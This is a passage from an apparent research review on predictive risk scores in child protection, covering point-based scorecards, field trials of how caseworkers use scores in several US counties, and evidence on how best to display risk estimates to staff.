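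Wang and colleagues found that models trained in Kentucky or in Broward County, Florida, tended to do worse in the other place. The two-year recidivism rate was 20.4% in Kentucky and 45.5% in Broward, partly because the Broward data counted all new charges, not just those that led to conviction. They recommend training a separate model for each place and updating it over time.

### Checking, contesting and gaming the points

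The best argument for visible points is that the person being scored can check them. A parent who sees "2 points: father in jail last year" can object if the record belongs to another man, and anyone can redo the sum. Checking a score is much harder with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), where one phone call can change six overlapping features.

Visible points also make it easy to adjust a score by hand, which is riskier. Wang and colleagues suggest that a user could subtract 3 points for drug treatment to offset the 4 points added for drug arrests. Nobody has tested whether the adjusted score corresponds to an accurate probability, and the same is true of the changes that Allegheny's workers wanted to make.

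Easy arithmetic matters less where software calculates the score, as *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) notes about hospital dashboards. Software also calculates the score at a child protection hotline, so a simple point system would help mainly by letting the hotline check the result.

Staff who can see the points can also game the score more easily, and the AFST's designers told screeners little about the model because of this risk. The risk is smaller for items like age or past convictions, which come from records. For items that depend on a worker's judgement, an agency could check for an unusual number of totals just above the threshold.

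Points, like feature contributions, don't show why a feature matters. The PSA's 2 points for an earlier sentence to incarceration don't mean that jail makes people more likely to reoffend. A feature missing from a scorecard can also still be relevant. For example, oval shape lowers the risk on one of the two tumour scorecards but doesn't appear on the other.

### Structured Decision Making and local validation

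Structured Decision Making, the most common questionnaire in child protection, is also a point system: each answer adds or deducts points. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) write in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* that many states and counties use the same weights, typically without validating them locally. (Vaithianathan helped develop the AFST, which competes with such questionnaires.) Because the questionnaire relies on workers' answers, it can include concerns that no database holds, but it is also more open to error and gaming than a tool based on records.

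A tool with shared weights can still be useful. Ustun and Rudin describe CHADS₂, a stroke score whose points came from a panel of experts. It still has a table that gives a probability for each total, from 1.9% for a total of 0 to 18.2% for a total of 6. A county could make such a table for its own questionnaire by counting outcomes at each total.

This would correct the probabilities but not the ranking. If a question is unrelated to the outcome in that county, its points will still rank some families above others, and the county would need to fit new weights.

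A county with linked records could also fit a short scorecard and compare it with its larger model. Allegheny County compared LASSO, random forests and XGBoost for version 2 of the AFST but did not report a scorecard, so it is unclear how much less accurate a simpler tool would have been there.

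## What frontline staff do with the scores

Most studies of risk scores compare decisions made with and without a tool, or ask staff afterwards how they used it. Douglas County, Colorado, let researchers record caseworkers' meetings soon after it introduced its tool. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman studied transcripts of 41 meetings, which covered 207 referrals. The recordings came from a randomized trial, so only some teams could open the score.

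A team reviewed the family's history, then the new report, and discussed the case. The team opened the score only after these steps, which took about ten minutes on average. The score appeared on a dial beside a chart of the predicted placement rate at each of the twenty scores. All the caseworkers had taken a three-hour training course, but it left out the technical details, and some admitted that they hadn't read the materials.

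### How caseworkers explained scores away

The caseworkers discussed the score but never the chart of placement rates next to it, and they didn't know what to do with scores in the middle of the scale. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and another called such scores "useless". A team could have agreed that, say, a 10% risk justified an investigation, and then used the chart to look up which scores were above that line, but none did. Wildeman and colleagues suggest that the large number showing the score may have drawn attention away from the chart, or that the rates for middle scores were too similar to seem important.

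Caseworkers questioned a score and looked for faults in the tool only when it didn't match the team's view. Some objections were sound. One team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a parent the child didn't stay with overnight. Other objections came from mistakes about the model, which used child welfare and public benefit records but no criminal records. One caseworker thought a score was low because the family's only history was a single drink-driving charge.

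This habit wastes most of a score's value, because the team discounted the score when it disagreed with them, which is when it is most likely to improve a decision.

Wildeman and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the outcome. In one, a team had decided to screen out an allegation of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led them to reconsider the child's cuts, which might have come from scratching. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert the colleagues handling an open referral about the same child.

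They also tested whether decisions followed the scores and found no relationship. Each extra point was associated with a change of −0.02 in the log-odds of an investigation (p = 0.72). This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because the standard error of 0.04 gives a 95% interval from about −0.10 to 0.06 per point. With a score ten points higher, the odds of an investigation could therefore be less than half as high or almost 80% higher. Even a clear relationship would not have shown that the score influenced anyone, because the teams and the model both used the family's history.

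The transcripts also come from only one county during the tool's first months, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. The transcripts don't show whether the teams were right to dismiss the scores, because the study didn't follow what happened to the children.

The larger trial in Douglas County, by Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025), compared the decisions of teams with and without the score. Teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones, according to the transcript study. The trial also found that teams with the score had slightly shorter discussions. But it could not detect effects on children, partly because of the pandemic and partly because the researchers randomized teams each day rather than families. A family could therefore be in the control group for one referral and not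 for the next. If half of all teams had the score, a family with three referrals had a 7 in 8 chance that at least one team saw it. This made the two groups of families harder to distinguish over time.

### A trial that measured children's health

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills describe a trial in another Colorado county that avoided this problem. It covered 4,681 children in 2,832 referrals between November 2020 and March 2022. The software randomly assigned each household to a group at its first referral and kept it there afterwards. About 170 workers took turns on teams of around five, and they were free to ignore the score.

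A team member read the caller's account aloud, and then someone, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. Except for families in the control group, whose scores were hidden, the screen showed the display described earlier, with the family's highest score in large type. The chart in the corner showed that the chance of removal within two years was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20. The teams wrote down a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available. They then continued the discussion until everyone agreed on a decision.

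Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records and counted six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect. The p-value in the table is the chance of a difference at least this large if the tool had no effect.

| Hospital visits | Per 100 children, without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority | 54.3 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.068 |
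| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Intentional injury | 1.5 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosis of maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 0.585 |

All six changes are in the right direction, but none is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The 95% interval for injury visits runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of 2%. The main evidence is an index that averages the six outcomes, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). That is about a ninth of the gap between children who entered foster care during the trial and those who didn't.

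The researchers had registered the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them, and the method makes some difference. Several other weightings give similar results, but counting each hospital visit only once gives a fall of 13% with a p-value of 0.100. The clearest result is that the share of children in the top 1% of the index, the worst off, fell from about 1.5% to 0.6% (p = 0.004), although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

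Two checks support the finding. The total number of hospital visits barely changed, so families don't seem to have stopped seeking care. For 11% of the treatment group, workers tried to open the score but couldn't because of a fault, and those children did no better than the control group. The trial found no significant effect on new referrals or removals, but it was too small to detect even a large effect on removals. The score probably did help children, but the 21% estimate is uncertain, and because it only just passed the threshold for statistical significance, it is more likely to be too high than too low.

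### Better decisions without following the score

With or without the score, the teams investigated about 30% of the children, and they investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children about equally often. So they didn't achieve the improvement by following the score. The rates for high and low scorers were similar partly because staff had often investigated high-scoring families recently, and because state law requires some investigations whatever the score.

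The teams seem to have changed which children they chose at each score. In an invented example, a team always investigates 30 of 100 high-scoring children and 30 of 100 low-scoring ones.

| Children | In danger | Found without the score | Found with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 high-scoring | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| 100 low-scoring | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The team misses 13 children in danger without the score and 7 with it. The investigation rate is 30% throughout, and a test like the one in Douglas County would find no relationship between scores and decisions in either column. An agency that judged its tool by how often staff agreed with it would conclude that the tool had no effect.

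Two results from the trial fit this account. Among children the teams screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower if the team had seen the score, although this estimate is imprecise. Nobody investigated these children, so better selection is the most likely reason. Investigators, who didn't normally see the score, also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% in the control group.

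The teams' notes suggest how the score might have helped. When teams had the score, their notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to include words about timing, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). The model used the family's past but not the current allegation, so only the workers could answer questions about what had changed. Nearly all of the benefit came from complicated referrals. The harm index fell by about 0.10 standard deviations where the notes contained a sign of doubt, such as a question mark or the word "unclear", but it didn't fall in the other referrals.

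Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved workers from having to piece together a long history, so they could focus more on the new report. This is plausible, but the researchers chose the word lists themselves, and a note may leave out what decided a case. They also can't rule out the simpler explanation that seeing any number on the screen would have reminded the team to consider the family's history, in which case the exact score would hardly have mattered.

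The score may have been useful even to workers who misread it. As in Douglas County, the workers seem to have discussed only the number from 1 to 20, not the placement rates beside it. Someone who took a 15 to mean a 75% risk would overestimate the risk about fivefold, since the chart gave 14%, but might still do something useful, such as asking what had changed since the last referral. A team that believed the 75% might also investigate a family needlessly. The trial didn't test what workers thought the numbers meant.

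Following the score more closely might have added little. Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured this rule, it did no better than teams that could see the score, as long as the assumed effect of an investigation was realistic. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out, the later harm index was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average in the control group, but only 0.1 above when teams could see the score (p = 0.070 for the difference). A rule requiring investigation at a score of 20 might therefore have helped teams without the score more than teams that could see it.

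The results on race are much less certain. Among children with below-median scores, teams without the tool investigated Black children about 43 percentage points more often than other children. With the tool, the gap was about 2 points. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. Across all scores, the estimated reduction in the gap was 13 points and could easily be due to chance. An earlier draft also reported a highly significant reduction in differences in harm between groups, but the researchers traced that result to a software error and corrected it.

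### Morning and afternoon teams

Haim and Vaithianathan studied a third county, where a technical limit meant teams could see the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. Each team had a facilitator and up to three caseworkers, who discussed up to four referrals in an hour. From December 2021, the facilitator's screen in morning sessions showed a score from 1 to 20, a colour from green to red and a label from "very low" to "very high".

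They conclude that the tool led teams to investigate fewer low-risk families, or to choose a less intrusive kind of assessment, and that these effects faded. The dataset has about 130,000 records, but the regressions on investigations use far fewer. One, with 6,845 records, compares referrals where the team used the score with those where it didn't. After adjustment, teams that used the score were about 9 percentage points less likely to screen in low-risk children. But teams chose whether to open the score, so the referrals where they used it may have differed from the others.

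Another regression, with about 22,800 records, is a fairer test because it compares referrals by whether the score was available. In this regression, the reduction for low-risk children is about 4 points. There also seems to be an increase of about 5 points for children labelled "high", although according to the paper's summary the effects did not extend to higher-risk referrals.

A more basic weakness of the design is that it lacks separate morning and afternoon rates from before the tool arrived. Haim and Vaithianathan describe their method as comparing the difference between morning and afternoon before and after the tool's arrival, but they also say that this was impossible because unreliable timestamps kept them from telling the sessions apart throughout the study period. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, although average risk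 scores were the same. Without the earlier rates, nobody can tell how much of that gap already existed.

They also tested whether the colours mattered by comparing referrals just above and just below each boundary. Teams were more likely to investigate referrals just above the boundary between orange and red than those just below it. But at the boundary between "very low" and "low", they were less likely to investigate the referrals labelled as higher risk, which is the opposite of what you would expect. The other boundaries made no clear difference. With four boundaries and more than one outcome, an isolated result may well be due to chance.

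The benefit faded even though staff opened the score more often as time went on. They may have learned what score to expect, or opened it out of duty and then ignored it. In Allegheny County, the AFST raised the share of investigated children whose case led to further action or a new referral within 60 days, but Allegheny County DHS (2019) reports that the initial effect also partly wore off. In the Colorado trial, the benefit was about the same for children referred in the first three quarters of the sample and absent for those referred in the last quarter. That last group had the least time for a hospital visit to be recorded, so the trial can't show whether the benefit would have lasted.

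### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

A software fault in Allegheny County gave the model wrong values for some of its inputs, so some families got scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the scores that screeners saw with the scores that correct inputs would have produced. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

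This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the screeners noticed the errors. A screener who ignored the tool and relied on the call and the records would also disagree more often with wrong scores than with right ones. Decisions did change after the county introduced the tool, so the screeners can't all have ignored it. They probably weighed both the score and their own reading of the case, which limits the damage from a faulty score even if nobody notices the fault.

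Interviews with Allegheny's workers about the AFST give a similar picture. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) reports that the workers had little official information about the model, so they formed their own theories by noticing which families got high scores. They relied on the score less when they knew something that the records didn't show. They also knew that the model predicted placement over two years, while their job was to judge whether a child was safe now. Some felt pressure from the county about how they used the tool, which may lead people to follow a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

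Caseworkers in Douglas County tested their theories about the score by guessing it before they opened it. In one meeting, a caseworker stuck with a guess of 8 after hearing that the family's history was "not too bad". Guessing can teach staff that a long history produces a high score, but not what share of children with a score of 15 enter foster care, because staff never see enough outcomes to work that out.

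Workers' judgement can also reduce the racial disparities a model would produce by itself. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng et al., 2022) compared Allegheny's actual decisions with those the score alone would have produced. The gap in screen-in rates between Black and White children would have been 20 percentage points under the score alone, but was 9 points in practice. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses.

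This finding and Rittenhouse and colleagues' result that the tool narrowed the racial gap can both be true, because the two studies make different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers using the tool with workers before it existed, while Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with the tool alone. Decisions made by staff using the score could have a smaller racial gap than decisions made by either alone. Neither comparison shows what gap the actual danger to children would justify.

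Experience also seems to affect how closely staff follow the score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the score more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. When referrals had the same score and similar characteristics, senior workers were also far more likely to screen them in. In the Sibyl study, non-experts likewise relied on the model more than screeners did. New workers may rely on the score because they have less to compare it with, or experienced ones may know when to depart from it. These findings don't show which group decided better, but they suggest that an agency with high staff turnover could become more dependent on its tool without changing any policy.

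### When high scores do change decisions

In Northampton County, staff responded to high scores much more directly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a score with the usual case records. For children at the highest predicted risk, access to the score increased foster care placements and services. Decisions about lower-risk children changed little. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

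This is strong evidence that a score can change decisions without taking discretion away from staff. It is harder to say whether the changes were good for the children. A child in foster care is no longer living in the home that someone reported, so part of the fall in new referrals may come from the extra placements. The Colorado trial's hospital records are a better measure of harm because no child protection worker decides what goes into them. If supervisors remove more children because of high scores, a tool that predicts placement will also later look more accurate than it was.

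### Why the results differ

The Colorado studies cover three counties. Grimon and Mills say the Douglas County trial took place in a different agency from theirs. Their county was using its tool by November 2020, more than a year before the one Haim and Vaithianathan studied. About 4% of the children in the trial were Black, compared with 17% in the morning and afternoon study. Haim and Vaithianathan don't name their county or state, but its screening teams work much like those elsewhere in Colorado, and Allegheny County DHS (2024) lists Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas as separate users in the state. The Douglas transcripts and the Douglas trial overlap, so they count as evidence from one place.

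The studies took place in separate counties, but they are less independent than that makes them look. Vaithianathan's research centre in Auckland developed the tools used in all three counties, and she co-wrote the morning and afternoon study. Her centre also supplied the scores and the random assignments for Grimon and Mills, whose trial belongs to a research programme that she and Putnam-Hornstein lead. The researchers had to drop 238 children from that trial because an error in the centre's code affected some of the assignments. The Douglas transcript study, by researchers who had no part in building the tool, has the least favourable results, but it also measured something different, so its results are not good evidence of bias in the other studies.

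| Place | When staff see the score | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas County | After a first decision | Two changed decisions in the transcripts |
| Grimon and Mills's county | After the caller's account, before the discussion | Less harm, same investigation rate |
| Haim and Vaithianathan's county | During morning meetings | Small changes, mostly for low-risk families |
| Northampton County | With the case records | More placements and services at the highest risk |
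| Allegheny County | Before the screener's recommendation | More investigations of high-scoring families |

Team discussion can't explain the differences within Colorado, because all three counties used teams. Discussion might still help everywhere, since colleagues can correct one another's mistakes about a score. In the trial, larger teams had somewhat greater gains for disadvantaged groups, but no detectable advantage in reducing harm overall. The county didn't assign team sizes at random.

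Timing is a more plausible explanation. In Douglas County, teams had already formed a view when they saw the score, and people who have just argued for a decision tend to defend it. In the trial, teams saw the score before they had decided, so it could shape what they asked next. An agency might still prefer to show the score late, as Douglas County did, because an early score could anchor the whole discussion. The Colorado results suggest that showing it late protects workers' independence but makes the score easier to dismiss. However, the counties differed in many other ways, and none of these studies varied only the timing.

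Training may also have played a part. Before the trial, workers practised with examples that showed why they shouldn't decide by the score alone. One was a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which the law requires the county to investigate. At the end of the trial, supervisors correctly recalled that the tool only summarized history. By contrast, some Douglas caseworkers didn't know which records their tool used, even after three hours of training. However, the trial's supervisors were talking to researchers, and people who describe a tool accurately in an interview may still misuse it in a busy meeting.

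Default rules explain part of the contrast with Allegheny County, where screeners have to justify closing a high-scoring referral. None of the three Colorado tools recommended an action. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could require teams to explain why they screen out high-risk families, since a score that nobody has to act on may lose its influence. But the trial's teams reduced harm without such a rule, which is a reason for caution. A default makes staff follow the score more often, which is an improvement only if the score is a better guide than their own judgment informed by it.

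Finally, some of the disagreement may come from small samples. If half of the 207 Douglas referrals had a score, two changed decisions is a rate of about 2%, with a 95% interval from 0.6% to 7%. In the trial, investigators found injuries on 5 more of every 100 children they visited, or 1.5 more of every 100 children referred. To find those children without doing more investigations, teams had to screen in 1.5 children they would otherwise have screened out, and screen out 1.5 others. That makes about 3 changed decisions per 100 children referred, which is well within the Douglas interval. The tools could therefore have had similar effects in the two counties, even though one study describes staff ignoring the tool and the other describes the tool protecting children.

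## How to show risk to staff usably and honestly

The trials in Colorado and Pennsylvania tested whether staff do better with a score, but not how best to show one. Most of the evidence on wording and layout comes from courts and medicine, where researchers give participants a written case and vary only how they state the risk. This isolates the effect of the wording well, but the participants' answers don't affect real families, so people may read the risk differently at work.

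### Labels and numbers

Readers disagree widely about what risk words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025), users of Scottish avalanche forecasts put "possible" at 35% on average, "likely" at 59% and "very likely" at 79%, but individual answers covered almost the whole scale. Words can also make a risk sound much larger than it is. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (2026) describes a study of 120 patients taking statins. On average, patients estimated the chance of a side effect at 34% when it was described as "common" and at 8% when it was given as the equivalent number.

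Professionals have the same trouble with labels they use at work. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues (2023), in *What's Risk Got to Do With It*, gave 309 juvenile court judges and probation staff a description of a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, with a risk label, and asked how likely he was to commit another crime within a year. The average answer was 17% for "low", 37% for "moderate" and between 51% and 55% for both "high" and "very high", so the top two labels meant nearly the same thing to them. Answers for "low" ranged from 0% to 50%.

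People whose private estimates were higher were more likely to say they would send the boy to a residential facility after he failed a drug test, while the label had no detectable effect of its own. Of the 33 people who said their local tool reported a percentage, 18 had misremembered, since they worked in states whose tools don't report one.

Forensic evaluators often prefer labels to numbers. According to *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a main reason is that they doubt the research behind specific numbers and worry that their precision would mislead a court. Rounding the numbers mostly addresses the worry about precision. A reader who gets only a label still has to guess a number, and usually knows less than the evaluator.

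Readers may not accept a number, and those who do may still disagree about whether it is high. In *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is* (Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues, 2019), readers put a risk at 62% when the expert had put it at 17% over seven years and 31% over ten. In *Risk Perception and Risk Communication* (Rodriguez, Lowder and Frye, 2025), 298 judges, pretrial officers, prosecutors and defence lawyers saw a defendant's risk as a percentage. Many interpreted it subjectively or made up their own criteria for what counted as risky. An agency that shows staff a number also needs to give them something to compare it with.

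### Frequencies, percentages and framing

In an often-cited experiment, *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) found that people judged a patient to be much more dangerous when the risk was given as "2 out of 10" than as "20%". They thought frequencies evoke more frightening images because readers picture the people who become violent.

Newer results don't fit this well. Zottola, Desmarais and colleagues (2023), in *Pretrial Risk Assessment, Release Recommendations, and Racial Bias*, varied the format for 246 people who work in pretrial courts and found no difference in whether they recommended release. But only about 123 people saw each format, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. *From numerical to empathy* (2025) found the opposite pattern for small risks. Estimates were about 14 points higher with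 "X%" than with "X in 100", and about 24 points higher with "1 in X" than with "X in 100". A display that shows "1 in 5" for one child and "9 in 100" for another could therefore distort the comparison.

The evidence on framing is just as mixed. *Communicating Risk Information at Criminal Sentencing in Pennsylvania* (Ruback, Kempinen and colleagues, 2016) summarizes a 2011 study in which people were more willing to commit someone described as 26% likely to be violent than someone described as 74% likely not to be. Zottola and colleagues compared stating the chance of success with stating the chance of failure and again found no difference. An agency can avoid choosing between frames by giving both numbers, as in "20 entered foster care, 80 did not", which adds a few words.

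How the outcome is described may also matter. *Communicating Violence Risk* tested whether a vivid account of violence makes psychologists more cautious than a bland one, and Ruback and colleagues report that it did. This is a reason to write "entered foster care" on the screen rather than "torn from home" or "left in danger".

The best argument for frequencies is that they make the writer say whom the number describes. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) makes this point about "X out of 100 people like you", and also recommends icon arrays, grids of 100 small figures with some coloured in. In a randomized survey about birth choices, *How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?* (2025), respondents liked a grid of 100 people more than the other graphics and read it correctly most often. These results concern patients and the public, who may see such a number only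 once. A screener sees several a day, so the grid probably belongs in training, with plain numbers on the screen.

### Ranges and reasons

Showing a range instead of a single figure seems to have little effect on decisions. Rodriguez and colleagues gave some participants a single figure of 30%, 40% or 50% and others a range of 30% to 50%, and the two groups made similar decisions.

Kawakami and colleagues showed Allegheny's workers a sketch of the score as a range, with a probability curve drawn over it. Two workers said they would ignore the curve and use its peak, and another expected to be "even more confused". One screener made the reasonable mistake of thinking that the lower end was for families whose earlier reports had proved unfounded. The workers responded better to a warning that a case was unusual or that information was missing. One recalled a child with serious behavioural health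 diagnoses who got a low score because the treatment had taken place in another county, and whose case the agency ended up investigating.

Ruback and colleagues ran the most useful experiment on how much detail to show. They sent six real criminal cases, each condensed to a page, to judges, prosecutors, public defenders and probation officers in four Pennsylvania counties, including Allegheny. Of those emailed, 200 people (21%) finished. For each case, participants estimated the chance of a new arrest within three years, saw the tool's result and estimated again. Some saw only the total score, some also saw the factors that had added points, and some saw the whole scale. Everyone saw the rearrest rate for each possible score, in a table or a graph.

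People strongly preferred more detail. When they ranked the six versions, with 6 as the best, the full scale with a graph averaged 4.9 and the bare score with a table averaged 2.4. But the amount of detail made no detectable difference to their estimates, and the choice between table and graph made only a slight difference, in the burglary cases. The sample was too small to rule out modest effects.

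The tool's result itself led people to change 45% of their estimates, though not by much. In the four cases where the average estimate changed significantly, it moved between 15% and 39% of the way towards the tool's figure. The largest shift was for a man convicted of dealing drugs, where the average estimate fell from 64% to 50% when the tool gave 26%.

### A display for one invented referral

Suppose a teacher reports two siblings, Mia and Leo, for neglect. The invented county from earlier now has outcomes for 8,000 investigated children, 400 at each of the twenty score levels. On the old scale, Leo would have a 17 and Mia an 11, and the family's screen would show only the 17. A better screen might look like this:

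```
REFERRAL OF 4 DECEMBER 2026                   Records up to 3 December

CHANCE OF ENTERING FOSTER CARE WITHIN 2 YEARS IF WE INVESTIGATE

            Of 100 children with      Range for    Of 100 investigated
            about this estimate       that rate    children overall
  Mia (9)    9 entered, 91 did not     7 to 12      13
  Leo (4)   20 entered, 80 did not    16 to 24      13

LEO: RECORDS THAT COUNTED MOST                  If the record is wrong
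  Raised it    3 earlier referrals               12 of 100
               (Jun 2024, Nov 2025, Mar 2026)
  Raised it    Father in county jail             14 of 100
               (Feb to Apr 2026)
  Lowered it   No earlier foster care            26 of 100
               (county records since 2015)

MISSING FROM THIS ESTIMATE
  Today's call. Records from other counties and states.
  Private health care.
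```

The screen shows the rate without a score from 1 to 20. Douglas County's caseworkers talked about the large score and ignored the placement rates beside it, so the surest way to get staff to use the rate is to show it alone. The agency can still keep the score in the software if a policy depends on it.

The ranges are 95% intervals for the rate among 400 past children, not for Leo's own risk, and the column heading is meant to make that clear.

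The figures on the right come from recalculating the estimate without one record. If the jail record added 0.4 to Leo's log-odds, for example, removing it lowers his 20% to 14%. The heading "If the record is wrong" is there so that readers check the record rather than treat it as a cause.

| Line | Reason for it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome and time span | A number means little without the event it predicts | Judgement |
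| "20 entered, 80 did not" | Labels leave readers to guess, and framing may matter | Experiments, with mixed results on framing |
| Same denominator for both children | "1 in 5" can seem larger than "20 in 100" | One experiment outside child protection |
| 13 of 100 overall | Readers otherwise invent their own standard for "high" | Judgement, prompted by Rodriguez and colleagues |
| Range | The past cases are limited in number | Judgement, since a range changed no decisions |
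| Each child separately | A family's highest score hides which child it belongs to | Judgement |
| Records with dates | Staff want to open and check them | Interviews and preferences, not better decisions |
| "If the record is wrong" | It prompts a check and discourages causal readings | Judgement |
| Missing information | Staff can add what they know and avoid counting facts twice | Interviews with Kawakami and colleagues |

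So more than half of the design is based on judgement, which is a reason to test it before using it. Going back to a bare score wouldn't solve this, because a bare score has no better evidence behind it.

Staff may also object to comparing one family with others. A supervisor in Allegheny County told Kawakami and colleagues that another family's case "doesn't relate to what's going on at your house". The heading reads "children with about this estimate" rather than "similar children" because the 400 past children may have had quite different circumstances.

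Sometimes the right display is no estimate:

```
NO ESTIMATE FOR THIS FAMILY
Reason: the family moved to the county in October 2026.
This does not mean low risk. Ask where they lived before.
```

An agency could use this screen in at least four situations:

- The family is new to the county, so its records may be empty for that reason alone.
- The software can't tell which of two people with similar names is the parent.
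- One of the databases has failed to update, so the inputs may be wrong.
- The law requires an investigation anyway, so the estimate can't change the screening decision.

The list and the cutoff for "new" are both matters of judgement. The second line of the message matters most, because a busy screener could easily mistake a blank for low risk.

### Detail and time

In Colorado, Zytek and colleagues saw teams spend most of each five-to-ten-minute meeting going over the facts of a case and only one or two minutes discussing the decision. A display that takes a minute to read would use up a good part of the meeting. The total time added over a year is less of a concern. One extra minute for each of the 15,768 referrals Allegheny County received in 2017 comes to 263 hours, or about seven working weeks for one person.

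The mock-up lists three records for the child at higher risk and shows everything else only after a click. People in Ruback and colleagues' experiment used the full scale without trouble, but they had about 35 minutes for six cases and the questions at the end, and no caller was waiting.

The order of the records may also matter. Zytek and colleagues warn that people may give too much weight to whatever comes first, so starting a list with reassuring facts could lead to different decisions than starting with worrying ones. They offered screeners a view with the two kinds side by side, which matched how the teams already talked. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* drew on a large review of research on health numbers and found too little evidence to support animated or clickable charts, although the review covered only members of the public.

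### Before or after the worker's own view

Seeing the estimate first may affect how staff interpret the call. De Beuf, van Es and colleagues (2025), in *Justice at Risk?*, tested a similar effect with 604 students and 75 adults eligible for jury service in Belgium and the Netherlands, where courts can see a defendant's risk of reoffending before they decide on guilt. Participants read about an assault, and some also read that the defendant had a high or low risk of reoffending. This information had no detectable effect on verdicts or ratings of the evidence, but those who read "low risk" found the defendant's denial more credible. Similarly, a low estimate might make a screener more willing to believe a parent's explanation for a bruise.

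Staff who see the tool's estimate only after making their own may hardly change their minds. In Ruback and colleagues' experiment, professionals moved less than halfway towards the tool's figure, perhaps partly because they had just written down their own estimates. No group saw the tool's figure first, so the experiment could not measure how much the order contributed.

As a compromise, the screener can write down the caller's account before opening the estimate, but record a decision only afterward. This keeps the account in the caller's terms and leaves the screener with no earlier decision to defend. Teams in Grimon and Mills's trial followed a similar order, but no experiment has tested that step on its own.

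### A number or a recommendation

When staff are shown a number, each worker has to decide how much risk is enough to act on, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that court professionals do this differently. A recommendation applies one threshold to everyone, but staff also vary in how often they follow recommendations. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* examined cases in which a tool recommended releasing a defendant before trial. About 15% of judges followed that advice less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time.

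When judges departed from the tool's recommendation, they often gave more weight to criminal history and the seriousness of the charge than the tool did. They may have had good reasons, or they may have counted convictions that the tool had already counted. Judges who see only "release" or "detain" can't tell whether they are double-counting, because the recommendation doesn't show what the tool included.

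A recommendation also combines a forecast with a policy about which mistakes are worse, so the two belong on separate lines. Under Leo's estimate, the county could add "County policy: a supervisor reviews any child at 20 of 100 or more". Staff can then accept the forecast but dispute the policy, and the county can change the policy without changing the model. The county should display such a rule only if it has adopted one, because a threshold picked by the software company would look just as official.

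### Middle scores

Douglas County's caseworkers found middle scores useless, so an agency might want to show only the extremes, which would save time and keep attention on the estimates that stand out.

How informative a number is depends on what the reader already believed. An estimate of average risk adds little for someone who expected average risk, but it is a large correction for someone who expected 60 in 100, and hiding it would prevent that correction. In Ruback and colleagues' experiment, one burglar scored 7, the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 14, and 42% of people changed their estimate after seeing the score. On average, estimates fell only slightly, from 64% to 61%, and stayed well above the tool's 47%.

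If the display hid middle scores, staff would also soon learn that a blank means "not extreme", and they might confuse it with the blank for a family without enough records. A better way to save time is to shorten the display. For a child near the county's average, one line would be enough, such as "11 of 100, close to the average of 13", with a link to the records.

### Testing a display before use

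The simplest test is to show staff the display and ask what it means:

- Which event does Leo's 20 refer to, and over what period?
- Of 100 children with this estimate, how many would you expect to enter foster care?
- Does the estimate include what the teacher said today?

The agency should look at the spread of answers as well as the average. In McPhee and colleagues' study, the averages rose in order from "low" to "high", and only the range of 0% to 50% showed how little people agreed. The agency should also count the people who can't repeat what was on the screen. McPhee and colleagues excluded 221 people for failing basic checks, 123 of whom had missed the question about the boy's risk level.

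The agency can also ask what the worker personally thinks Leo's chance is. A worker who answers "20" to the question about 100 children and "50" for Leo has understood the display and disagrees with it, perhaps for a good reason, while one who answers "85" to both has misread it. The agency needs both answers to tell whether it should improve the screen or talk with the worker about the model.

Testing a display on a few staff can reveal only large problems. If 12 of 15 screeners answer correctly, the 95% interval for the share of all screeners who would do so runs from 55% to 93%. That is precise enough to reject a display that most people misread, but not to choose between two decent ones.

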